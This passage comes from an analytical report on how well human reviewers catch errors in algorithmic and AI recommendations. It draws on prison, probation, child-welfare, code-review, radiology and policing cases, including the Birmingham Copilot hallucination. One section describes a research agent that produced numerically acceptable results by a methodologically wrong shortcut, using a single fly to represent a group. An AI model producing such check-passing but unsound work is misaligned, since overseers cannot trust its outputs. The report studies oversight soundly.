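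After a meeting, Emily asks each person privately for feedback. Before the next one, it passes the feedback on anonymously, asks the recipient to set a goal, and then asks about a time when they fell short of it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure. Noticing that their behaviour doesn't match their values is supposed to make people uncomfortable enough to change.

In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups, who already knew each other, held two 25-minute meetings to solve puzzles. They rated the second meeting, which followed the conversation with Emily, as better on four of five measures, including the quality of discussion and the influence of status. But every group held the ordinary meeting first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The paper's abstract says that Emily made speaking times more balanced. They did become more balanced, but the change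 was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15), and seven groups are too few to tell whether Emily had this effect.

Houtti and colleagues then tried Emily at a consulting firm with about 60 employees. Ten people used it before or after real meetings over three weeks. Their ratings of the meetings did not change significantly. In the laboratory, 20 of the 28 participants had given feedback, but only 4 of the 10 consultants did, and only one offered real criticism.

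In interviews, the consultants described several obstacles. They had clients waiting and rushed through the conversation, and one set the goal "get things done". Questions about inclusion seemed out of place in a short meeting about the day's tasks. People who received anonymous criticism could not judge whether the sender knew what they were talking about. Senior staff were less keen on the tool than junior staff, and one thought that employees who passed criticism through an AI would never learn to give it themselves. A simpler obstacle was probably that most of the meetings had only two people, so the recipient would know who had complained.

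Some consultants did find Emily useful for reflecting on their own behaviour, especially when it refused a hasty answer and asked them to think again. But an organisation that wants to collect doubts about AI recommendations is likely to face the same obstacles. A tool that gives junior staff a voice depends on senior staff to adopt it, and they may see less need for it. Emily did not deal with AI recommendations, and the study covered only ten people at one firm, so it can't show how common these obstacles are.

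### Practices for meetings

A panel can make objections easier without new software by changing the order in which people speak and what they have to write down. Older research gives some support to these practices, but there is much less evidence for using them on AI recommendations.

When Asch let participants write down their answers instead of saying them aloud, they conformed much less. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) also found less conformity when people answered anonymously. A private vote before discussion could therefore reveal that several members share a doubt each thought only they had.

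The panel should use the vote to find doubts rather than to make the decision. If each of three members has a 30% chance of doubting a wrong recommendation, a majority will reject it only about 22% of the time, but at least one member will doubt it about 66% of the time. A panel that reviews a recommendation again whenever any member doubts it would catch many more errors, though it would also reopen many good recommendations.

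Announcing who voted for what could worsen the group's decision. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. It may be better for the chair to report only that someone has a doubt and ask what evidence would resolve it. None of the group experiments with AI described above tested a private vote. The closest evidence is mixed and comes from individual reviewers who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's.

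**The leader speaks last.** Matie Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to state their preferred solution at the start and others to hold back and encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The experiment measured the discussion more than the quality of the decision, and it did not involve AI. Having the leader speak last may achieve less when there is an AI recommendation, because the panel has already heard an opinion before the meeting begins. If the head of personnel is known to like the tool, members can also infer from the ranking on the first page what the head will say. Withholding the ranking until members have looked at a few files would better serve the rule's purpose, but this also needs testing.

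Chiang and colleagues tested the use of an appointed challenger on AI recommendations, but their challenger was software, so a person might not do equally well in the role. Nemeth and colleagues' results suggest that a panel should first find out whether anyone sincerely disagrees, and ask that person to explain their view without calling them the devil's advocate. Appointing a challenger is more useful when nobody has doubts, and rotating the role would keep one person from getting a reputation for being difficult.

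The Delphi method is a thorough version of having people write comments before a discussion. They write down estimates anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and sometimes their reasons, and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed comparisons with ordinary discussion groups and found that Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. Most of that evidence concerns forecasts and estimates, and none of the experiments above tested written comments on an AI recommendation.

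Members might now ask a chatbot to draft their comments. Five comments from the same chatbot could then contain the same mistake, and the panel would take this for agreement among five people. As with written justifications, the chair could ask each member for a detail they had checked, preferably one the others might not know. This would also address the problem that Stasser and Titus found. The junior member could then write that she had played the recording and that the transcript leaves out a sentence, and the panel would see this before anyone had defended the score.

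## Records and fieldwork from organisations

Many organisations record what a tool recommended and what people then decided, though doubts that nobody voices in a meeting go unrecorded. In some cases researchers also know the outcomes. Several of these records come from prisons, courts and welfare agencies, where the tools produce statistical scores and are much simpler than today's language models, but the reviewer's task is similar.

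### Prison ratings that staff rarely change

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or break the conditions of a temporary release. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings on a list of risk factors. The tool calculates a rating, and about 100 "validators" decide whether it fits. Jordi Camps, an official in the justice department, said that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases. In *RisCanvi*, an El País article, Pascual (2021) reports that the same official said staff change only 1% of ratings.

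Both figures are estimates by an official, not published data. Gemma Galdón, whose firm was about to audit the tool, told Pascual that some users will always trust the software and simply validate its decision. Martínez Cristóbal argues from legal texts, technical evaluations and official documents that automation bias and pressure to be cautious have led staff to set their own judgment aside. That may be right, but such documents can't show how a validator reached a decision.

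Validators could often agree with RisCanvi without deferring to it if they and the tool use the same information and predict about equally well. Staff supply the answers from which the tool calculates its rating, so a validator who agrees with it may largely be agreeing with colleagues. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, describes it as comparable in accuracy to human experts and more lenient than they are.

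Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which ratings were wrong. A 2014 official report put the tool's sensitivity at 77% and its specificity at 57%. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated medium or high risk, but AlgorithmWatch and Pascual both explain the 77% as the share of prisoners rated medium or high risk who reoffended. That share would be only 18%, because an outside researcher cited by AlgorithmWatch calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. The three figures are consistent if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would then reoffend, and the tool would have flagged 85 of them, along with 383 of the 890 who did not.

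A medium rating may have been a fair description of the risk even for someone who didn't reoffend, because a person with a one-in-five chance of reoffending usually won't. Unlike a false claim about an applicant's payroll experience, which a panel can disprove, a risk rating can't be proved wrong by a single outcome. It therefore doesn't follow that validators should have overridden 82% of those ratings.

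The 2014 figures also describe an older version of the tool. One of the tool's creators told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015. A more recent audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found that the full version gave a high rating to only 19% of people who went on to commit any new offence, partly because its cut-off points are set to limit false alarms. The auditors recommended that the prison system, which had by then used the tool for about 15 years, start to record systematically who reoffends and who doesn't, both inside prison and after release.

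Even a precise override rate would leave out prisoners without a current rating. RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, when the newspaper Ara reported plans to update it. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. For 5,785 of them, staff had not done an assessment or had let it expire, so better review of the ratings would have made no difference in those cases.

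### Probation officers who made a score less accurate

The United States federal courts have much better data. Their probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores people on 15 factors and puts them in one of four risk categories. An officer who disagrees can change the category with a supervisor's approval. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years.

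Officers overrode 10.6% of the ratings, nearly always upwards. For the people whose ratings were changed, the new ratings predicted rearrest less well than the originals. Cohen and colleagues measure this by the chance that a rating ranks someone who was rearrested above someone who wasn't, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. That chance was 0.67 with the original ratings and 0.56 with the new ones.

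Nearly half of these overrides involved little individual judgment, because court policy allowed officers to move people convicted of sex offences to a higher category regardless of their score. Officers put 93% of those they moved in the top category, so the rating could do little to separate people who would reoffend from people who wouldn't.

The other large group, discretionary overrides, is more informative about review. Officers had to justify each one in writing, and prediction still got worse, from 0.67 to 0.63. The most common reason they gave was substance abuse, which the tool already counts, so an officer who raised a rating for that reason may have counted the same problem twice. However, there was no comparison group of officers who did not have to give reasons, so we can't tell whether the requirement deterred even worse overrides.

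Officers used their discretion to move about 5,100 people from low to low/moderate risk. Of those moved, 7.6% were rearrested, about the same as the 7.4% among everyone in the discretionary group whom the tool had originally rated low. The rate was 20.6% among people the tool itself had rated low/moderate.

Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, in which case the officers could have been right about the risk. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted ratings. This doesn't answer the objection, because both sets of ratings describe the same people and so must give the same overall rate. More helpfully, an earlier study of the tool found that people with overrides were rearrested at about the same rate as others with the same original rating. Either the officers had not seen any extra risk, or closer supervision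 happened to cancel it out, which seems less likely.

Officers may also have considered how serious a new offence would be. If so, they could reasonably supervise someone more closely even when rearrest was unlikely, but a test based on any rearrest would count this as a mistake. The courts changed the tool in mid-2017 to take more account of violence, so the figures describe an earlier version.

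Overrides had similar effects with other tools that Cohen and colleagues review. In a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, officers changed 6.5% of ratings and lowered more ratings than they raised, but prediction still got worse. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, officers changed 7% of ratings, and the decline in predictive accuracy was not statistically significant.

### A child-abuse hotline that displayed the wrong scores

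Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about the family to calculate a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory". The call worker can still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

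The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the tool, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. Because of the fault, the comparison was close to an experiment in which workers are deliberately given wrong recommendations.

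Workers ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases labelled "mandatory", and in 57% of those that had the label only because of a wrong score. They were much better at correcting for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

The investigations suggest that these decisions were good. In that range, the agency opened a case for the family after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers also took some account of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

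This is fairly strong evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm in serious, real decisions. The evidence is weaker for false alarms, since workers still followed more than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels. In this study, a wrong score means only that the tool displayed a different score from the one it should have, and even the intended score can be wrong about a family.

The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. Someone who heard a worrying call and found a long history in the records might have investigated regardless of the score. This kind of review is valuable because it doesn't depend on suspecting the tool, but it also gives nobody a reason to repair the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. They add that this might instead have discouraged workers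 from looking at the original records.

The call workers could listen to the call and look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that all of this helped, and they ask whether staff who start with the tool will do as well. Access to independent information may also explain why the call workers did better than the probation officers, whose reasons often repeated factors their tool had already counted. But the call-worker study mainly compares decisions with a corrected score, while the probation study compares ratings with later arrests, so it isn't certain that the call workers were better at predicting harm.

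Reviewers can also use their discretion unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see a risk score. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in overriding made racial disparities worse.

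| Tool | Period | Who can override | Override rate | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Official's estimates, around 2021 | Prison staff | 1% to 5% | Unknown |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment, US federal courts | 2012–2017 | Probation officers, with a supervisor's approval | 10.6% | Ratings predicted rearrest less well |
| Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County | 2016–2017 | Call workers, with a supervisor's approval for "mandatory" cases | 34% of "mandatory" labels | Workers rejected wrong labels more often |

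Of the three tools, the one with the highest override rate also has the best evidence that human review is useful. But three tools are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the rates covers only the highest-risk cases. An override rate alone also doesn't show whether review is good or bad, as the opening example of reviewers A and B illustrates.

### Code review when the amount of code doubles

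Software companies keep unusually complete records of review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before merging the change into the shared code. When an AI tool has written the change, the pull request is close to an AI recommendation. The developer who submits it is the first reviewer, and the colleague is the second.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the developers had roughly reached that goal, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

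| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to about 32%, and their number grew about ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the share they commented on fell from 39% to about 21%.

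Code quality apparently did not drop sharply. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had found little, so doing less of it did no harm.

The data can't establish this. Automated reviewers took over part of the work and may have caught the same errors. Developers might also have checked their own code more carefully. Someone has to notice a problem before a change is reverted, and fewer problems may be noticed when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues therefore claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

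The share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, so the researchers slightly understate the change when they also describe the merge rate as essentially flat. If each unmerged pull request counted as an override, the override rate would have risen by two thirds. But developers also abandon their own pull requests, and the AI-written ones were no less likely to merge than others once the researchers controlled for author, month and size.

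Compared with the same author's other work in the same month, AI-written code received about 9% more human comments after June 2025 and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, so reviewers did not treat it as less worthy of attention. The problem was the volume of work, and a company that asks for twice as much without planning for twice as much review should expect reviewers to approve more of it with just a click.

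This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic management, but larger datasets show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement had a formal human review, and the rate for those with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", but only about half of this group's pull requests had a review even at the start of 2024, before these AI tools were in use.

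*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did.

### What people do with AI outputs at work

Logs record that a reviewer approved a recommendation, but finding out how the reviewer decided takes fieldwork. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists at a large American hospital, where three departments used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first impression and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

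Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had worked out ways to question the tool by relating its results to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results had little influence there. A log from those two departments might contain many overrides, but the overrides wouldn't be evidence of careful review. The study describes how people worked and does not establish which department made the most accurate diagnoses.

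Some employees have to defend an AI decision without being able to change it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) summarises several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. At a large German bank that the researchers followed from 2019 to 2025, an AI system made loan decisions that loan officers had to explain to customers. The system gave the officers a few bullet points for each rejection. One reason might be an "unstable financial situation", even for a customer with a steady income and no other loans.

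Many officers didn't understand these reasons and were afraid to admit it, because customers expected them to be experts. They hid the AI's role and gave familiar banking reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits due to inflation, even when these didn't reflect the AI's rules. Customers sometimes noticed that the explanation didn't fit their finances, and some moved to another bank.

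The officers had no power to override the system, so they were not reviewers, and the case can't show how well people catch errors. It does show that asking an employee to explain a decision can produce a third kind of unfaithful reason. The AI's stated reasons may not have been its real ones, and the officer then replaced them with others that sounded better. Such an explanation seems hard to reconcile with the ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case, under which a customer should learn the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. An officer who sees that a reason doesn't fit the customer may also have found an error, which the bank could learn from if the officer reported it instead of covering it up.

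Employees do not always hide their use of AI. The researchers studied recruiters at a global consumer goods company from 2018 to 2022, and found that they enthusiastically adopted a tool that used data about past employees to predict how suitable candidates were. Harvard Business Review suggests that employees' response depends largely on whom they answer to and whom they have to convince. Both enthusiasm and embarrassment could keep an error from being discovered, but neither the bank case nor the recruitment case includes a count of errors.

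### How one laboratory checked the work behind an answer

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that gave AI agents routine research tasks. The scientists checked the results carefully because testing the agents was their job. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group.

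The agent's final numbers were within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of its answer alone. When the team looked at how the agent had reached them, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

This matters for reviewers who compare only an AI's conclusion with their own. They would reasonably accept this answer, and because it was right, accepting it would not count as overreliance. But they would also trust the same procedure next time, when the chosen fly might be unusually slow.

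Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Instead of reading everything, the laboratory's lead researcher looked for signs that only a sound analysis would produce. For a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

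The plot takes seconds to read, but some errors don't show in it. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines would still alternate, so the plot would look fine. Reviewers elsewhere could look for similar signs if they know the work well enough to think of them. For example, if the lowest-scoring applicants also have the shortest transcripts, that would suggest bad audio.

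The laboratory was an unusually favourable setting for review because its staff expected errors, had prepared the tasks themselves and could take time to investigate. Passi and Singh's examples show how a hidden error can pass a check of the output, but not how often this happens.

### What the records leave out

Many decisions determine what an organisation can later find out. If a call worker decides against an investigation, nobody visits the family to see whether that was right. A prisoner who stays in prison can't reoffend outside it. The cases with known outcomes are therefore a selected group, and a tool or reviewer may look better or worse in them than it would in the rest.

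Publication is also selective. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for disclosing the fault and say that such faults are common but rarely disclosed. An agency with careful reviewers has more reason to give researchers access, while one whose reviewers approve everything may never publish its override rate. Scandals can have the opposite effect by attracting investigators to agencies where review has failed.

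Most of these records also lack a comparison with cases that had no human review. The probation study can compare ratings before and after an override because officers left the original score on file, but it can't show what would have happened to the same people under the original level of supervision. He et al. can compare periods with more and less human review, but the tools, the code and the automated checks changed at the same time.

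An organisation that wants to judge its own reviewers could collect much better data than this:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, rationale and sources exactly as the reviewer saw them, with the tool's version | Later updates would otherwise make the decision impossible to reconstruct |
| The final decision, including acceptances | The override rate needs both |
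| The reviewer's own answer before seeing the AI's, in a sample of cases | It separates agreement from deference |
| Which files or sources the reviewer opened | It shows whether a check was possible at all |
| Later outcomes, and a second opinion on a random sample of cases | They help establish which recommendations were wrong |
| Cases in which the tool gave no recommendation | They reveal gaps like the expired prison ratings |

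The second opinion should come from someone who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. It should also cover accepted recommendations, since those contain the errors that reviewers missed. Organisations would often have to keep records for longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, because outcomes such as rearrest within two years take longer to observe. Recording which files people open is also surveillance. If managers use these records to rank employees, reviewers may open files without reading them.

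### Planting known errors

Even good logs can't count errors that nobody notices. An organisation can get around this by putting some errors in on purpose and counting how many its reviewers catch:

detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises of this kind. A hiring organisation could take recordings from volunteers, damage some of the transcripts, let the tool score them and mix the files into the panel's normal work. If it plants 50 errors over three months and the panel catches 20, the detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

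The result also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that got through. If the panel caught 30 real errors in the same period, and these are as easy to find as the planted ones, then

real errors ≈ 30 ÷ 0.40 = 75

and the panel missed about 45. The uncertainty is considerable. Allowing for the margin in the detection rate, the number missed could be anywhere from about 26 to 85. Still, an organisation that had thought its 30 corrections were proof of effective review would learn that more errors may have passed than the panel caught.

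Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because cruder errors would make the detection rate too high and the estimate of missed errors too low. It would help to measure detection separately for each kind of error, since a panel might catch nearly every missing qualification but almost no bad transcripts. The organisation should also have someone check a sample of overrides, because a panel could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

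Reviewers who know that some files contain planted errors will probably check more, so the measured rate may hold only while the tests continue, which is a reason to keep running them. Crediting reviewers for finding planted errors would also give them more reason to check, even when real errors are rare. But if managers punish reviewers for each planted error they miss, reviewers may start to reject good recommendations to be safe.

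Someone also has to keep a list of the planted files and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run a randomised trial with wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline, where a mistake could leave a child in danger. Such an agency could run the test on closed cases instead, but workers who know no child is at risk may check less carefully than on a real call.

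## Case reports of AI errors that passed review

Case reports describe real errors, not planted ones, that nobody withdrew in time. Newspapers and inspectors report failures far more often than successful reviews, so these cases can't show how often review fails.

### The order of events in Birmingham

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, and Maccabi's supporters were banned from the match. A police report on the risks mentioned an earlier match that never took place. The false information came from an AI tool. According to The JC, a Jewish newspaper, the report led to the ban.

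The dates don't support that. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the order of events. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote it as a letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026 and called his views preliminary.

A safety advisory group brings together the local authority, the emergency services, event organisers and others to advise on safety at an event. Birmingham's group got its assessment of the match from West Midlands Police, where a "gold" commander set the strategy and a "silver" commander planned the operation.

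| Date in 2025 | What happened | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The police held a video call with Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 | Nobody recorded the call, and the West Midlands attendee threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefed the group orally | His briefing was not materially inaccurate |
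| 10 October | The gold commander wrote to the group's chair | The letter was inaccurate in places and lacked balance |
| 16 October | The police briefed the group orally again, and the group advised a ban | The briefing did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | The group received a written report from the silver commander | It contained several inaccuracies, including the invented match |

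The chair asked for the written report after the public had heavily criticised the advice of 16 October, and the group was to use the report as the basis for reconsidering the issue. The invented match reached the group eight days after its first decision, so it could have influenced only the reconsideration.

Cooke adds that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. His letter gives no date for the AI search, so it is unclear whether they believed by then that the match had taken place. The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, states that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. The briefing could have supported a decision to keep the ban, but not the original advice, which came earlier.

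The ban was also the police's own recommendation, not the AI tool's. The tool supplied a false claim that the police used to support it. The group was reviewing the police's judgment, apparently without knowing that part of the evidence came from AI.

### One AI error among eight

Cooke's letter lists eight inaccuracies in the written report. One is an invented match, which a police interviewee told inspectors came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke does not connect any of the other seven with AI.

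| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Netherlands deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch police gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200; they said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
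| About 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned a single assault on a driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
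| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The invented match became the best-known of these errors but was probably one of the least influential. The sentence Cooke quotes about the match mentions no disorder. The claim about the river wrongly presented a victim as a group of attackers, which is a much stronger reason to keep supporters away.

The match was also the easiest error to catch. The police had given a date, an opponent and a competition, and anyone with a fixture list could have seen that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. Checking the river claim meant reading the Dutch reports or ringing Amsterdam. The police had assessed those reports themselves, so they were much better placed than the group to catch that error.

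### Why the police's case met so little challenge

Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected how the police reached their recommendation and how strongly they presented it. Nearly all the errors made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi's fans, which fits this explanation. Random carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

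The police had early chances to hear a different view. They spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to forces elsewhere that had dealt with Maccabi's fans more recently. They consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. A regional representative of the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, had already warned them that a ban could feel like an attack on Jewish people, a warning included in the force's own impact assessment.

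Some of the material in the written report had also skipped a routine check by the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke says that, as a result, the force did not validate everything it relied on. This is a more ordinary failure than uncritical trust in a machine, because the force already had checks in place and did not apply them to all the material.

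The police sent an unusually large number of representatives, of unusually high rank, to the group's meetings. Cooke also criticises how forcefully they put their case, and concludes that this left members "little or no option" but to accept a ban. This resembles the deference to rank found in studies of silence. Responsibility was also unclear. By his own account, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Secretary on 8 October that his force had recommended a ban but that the decision was the group's. The group depended on the police for its evidence.

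However, the letter doesn't establish that anyone in the group had doubts and kept them quiet. Cooke reviewed recordings of the group's meetings on 7 and 16 October and interviewed the chair, but he names no other member as an interviewee. Members may have believed the police. They also had reasons for caution besides the inaccurate claims, including the likelihood of wide-ranging protests, so a better-informed group might have given the same advice. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the police's recommendation.

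The chair asked for written evidence robust enough to support a major decision, but the report was less accurate than the oral briefings. A plausible reason is that the silver commander had to write it after recommending the ban, while the public was attacking that decision. Accountability experiments suggest that people in this position mostly look for arguments that support what they have already decided. The chair might have received better evidence by asking for it before 16 October, from someone who had not recommended the ban.

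### From denial to correction

On 23 November 2025 *The Sunday Times* published an article based on the leaked written report. The newspaper had asked Dutch police about some of the details, and they did not recognise parts of the account. Cooke does not say who first noticed that the West Ham match was invented.

Guildford told the inspectors that his force had not used AI to prepare the report, and he told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee the same on 6 January 2026. Another interviewee from his force contradicted him and called the match an AI hallucination, a false output that a model presents as fact. Guildford then corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee. The JC reports that he apologised, and that an ethics panel had questioned the force about its use of AI weeks before the report. *AI hallucination contributes to police chief's downfall* (Kaura, 2026) reports that he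 had retired by 19 January.

If Guildford believed his own denial, he didn't know there was any AI output, so he could not have asked anyone to check it. The ethics panel knew enough to ask about AI in general, but its questions did not keep the error out of the report.

### The recommendations and the misconduct investigation

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports the recommendation that event organisers and members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI tools and treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. The UK Resilience Academy is to put this into revised guidance by the end of 2026. The inspectors also want the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover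 AI in its guidance on intelligence, and chief constables to put quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments.

A declaration could have helped in Birmingham, because a member who read "source: Copilot search" beside the West Ham match would have had an obvious place to start checking. But the verification rule would have covered only the AI error, unless AI also produced some of the other seven errors. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work, but this would also have left those seven in the report. Sending all the material through the intelligence unit might have caught more of them.

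Other changes deal with the meetings themselves. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists the main changes planned for the national guidance in May, including the role of chairs, training for them, declarations of political interests and an escalation process. A formal escalation process could help someone who doubts a police assessment, though the process alone won't make a junior member feel safe using it.

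Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* reports the inspectors' concern that at events other than the Birmingham match, police forces and their partners "kept silent" despite worries about public safety. That silence could leave an event too dangerous, whereas in Birmingham a lack of challenge helped produce a restriction.

When the IOPC gave its latest account on 26 August 2026, its misconduct investigation was still open and covered five people. It saw an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member. The other two, both senior officers, were being investigated for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford may have failed to scrutinise the document properly. The IOPC stresses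 that the misconduct notices don't mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

Four of the five are or were senior officers, so this is so far not a simple case of a junior employee taking the blame for a system. It is too early to say who will face consequences.

### Deloitte's report on automated welfare penalties

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed a system that Australia's employment department uses to apply penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The department published Deloitte's report, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

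Deloitte's staff, and then the officials who accepted the report, could have checked the references and caught the errors. Instead, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he noticed a book attributed to a colleague, with a title outside her field. He had never heard of the book and immediately suspected AI.

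Rudge knew the colleague's work, so he didn't need to sample the references at random. An official without that knowledge could still have found the problem by searching for the title, but would first have had to pick that reference from well over a hundred.

Deloitte replaced the report in October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Kaura mentions this refund as a parallel to the Birmingham case. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a sound conclusion can have bad references. But Rudge told *The Guardian* that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. If so, the references were not the reasons for the conclusion, and correcting them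 could not show whether it was right.

### Invented studies in an Alaska school policy

Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to help draft a resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. Her department put the draft online before the state education board met in June 2024, without saying that she had used AI. In September, the *Alaska Beacon* reported that four of the draft's six citations were to journal articles that did not exist. The journals were real, but the links led to work on other subjects.

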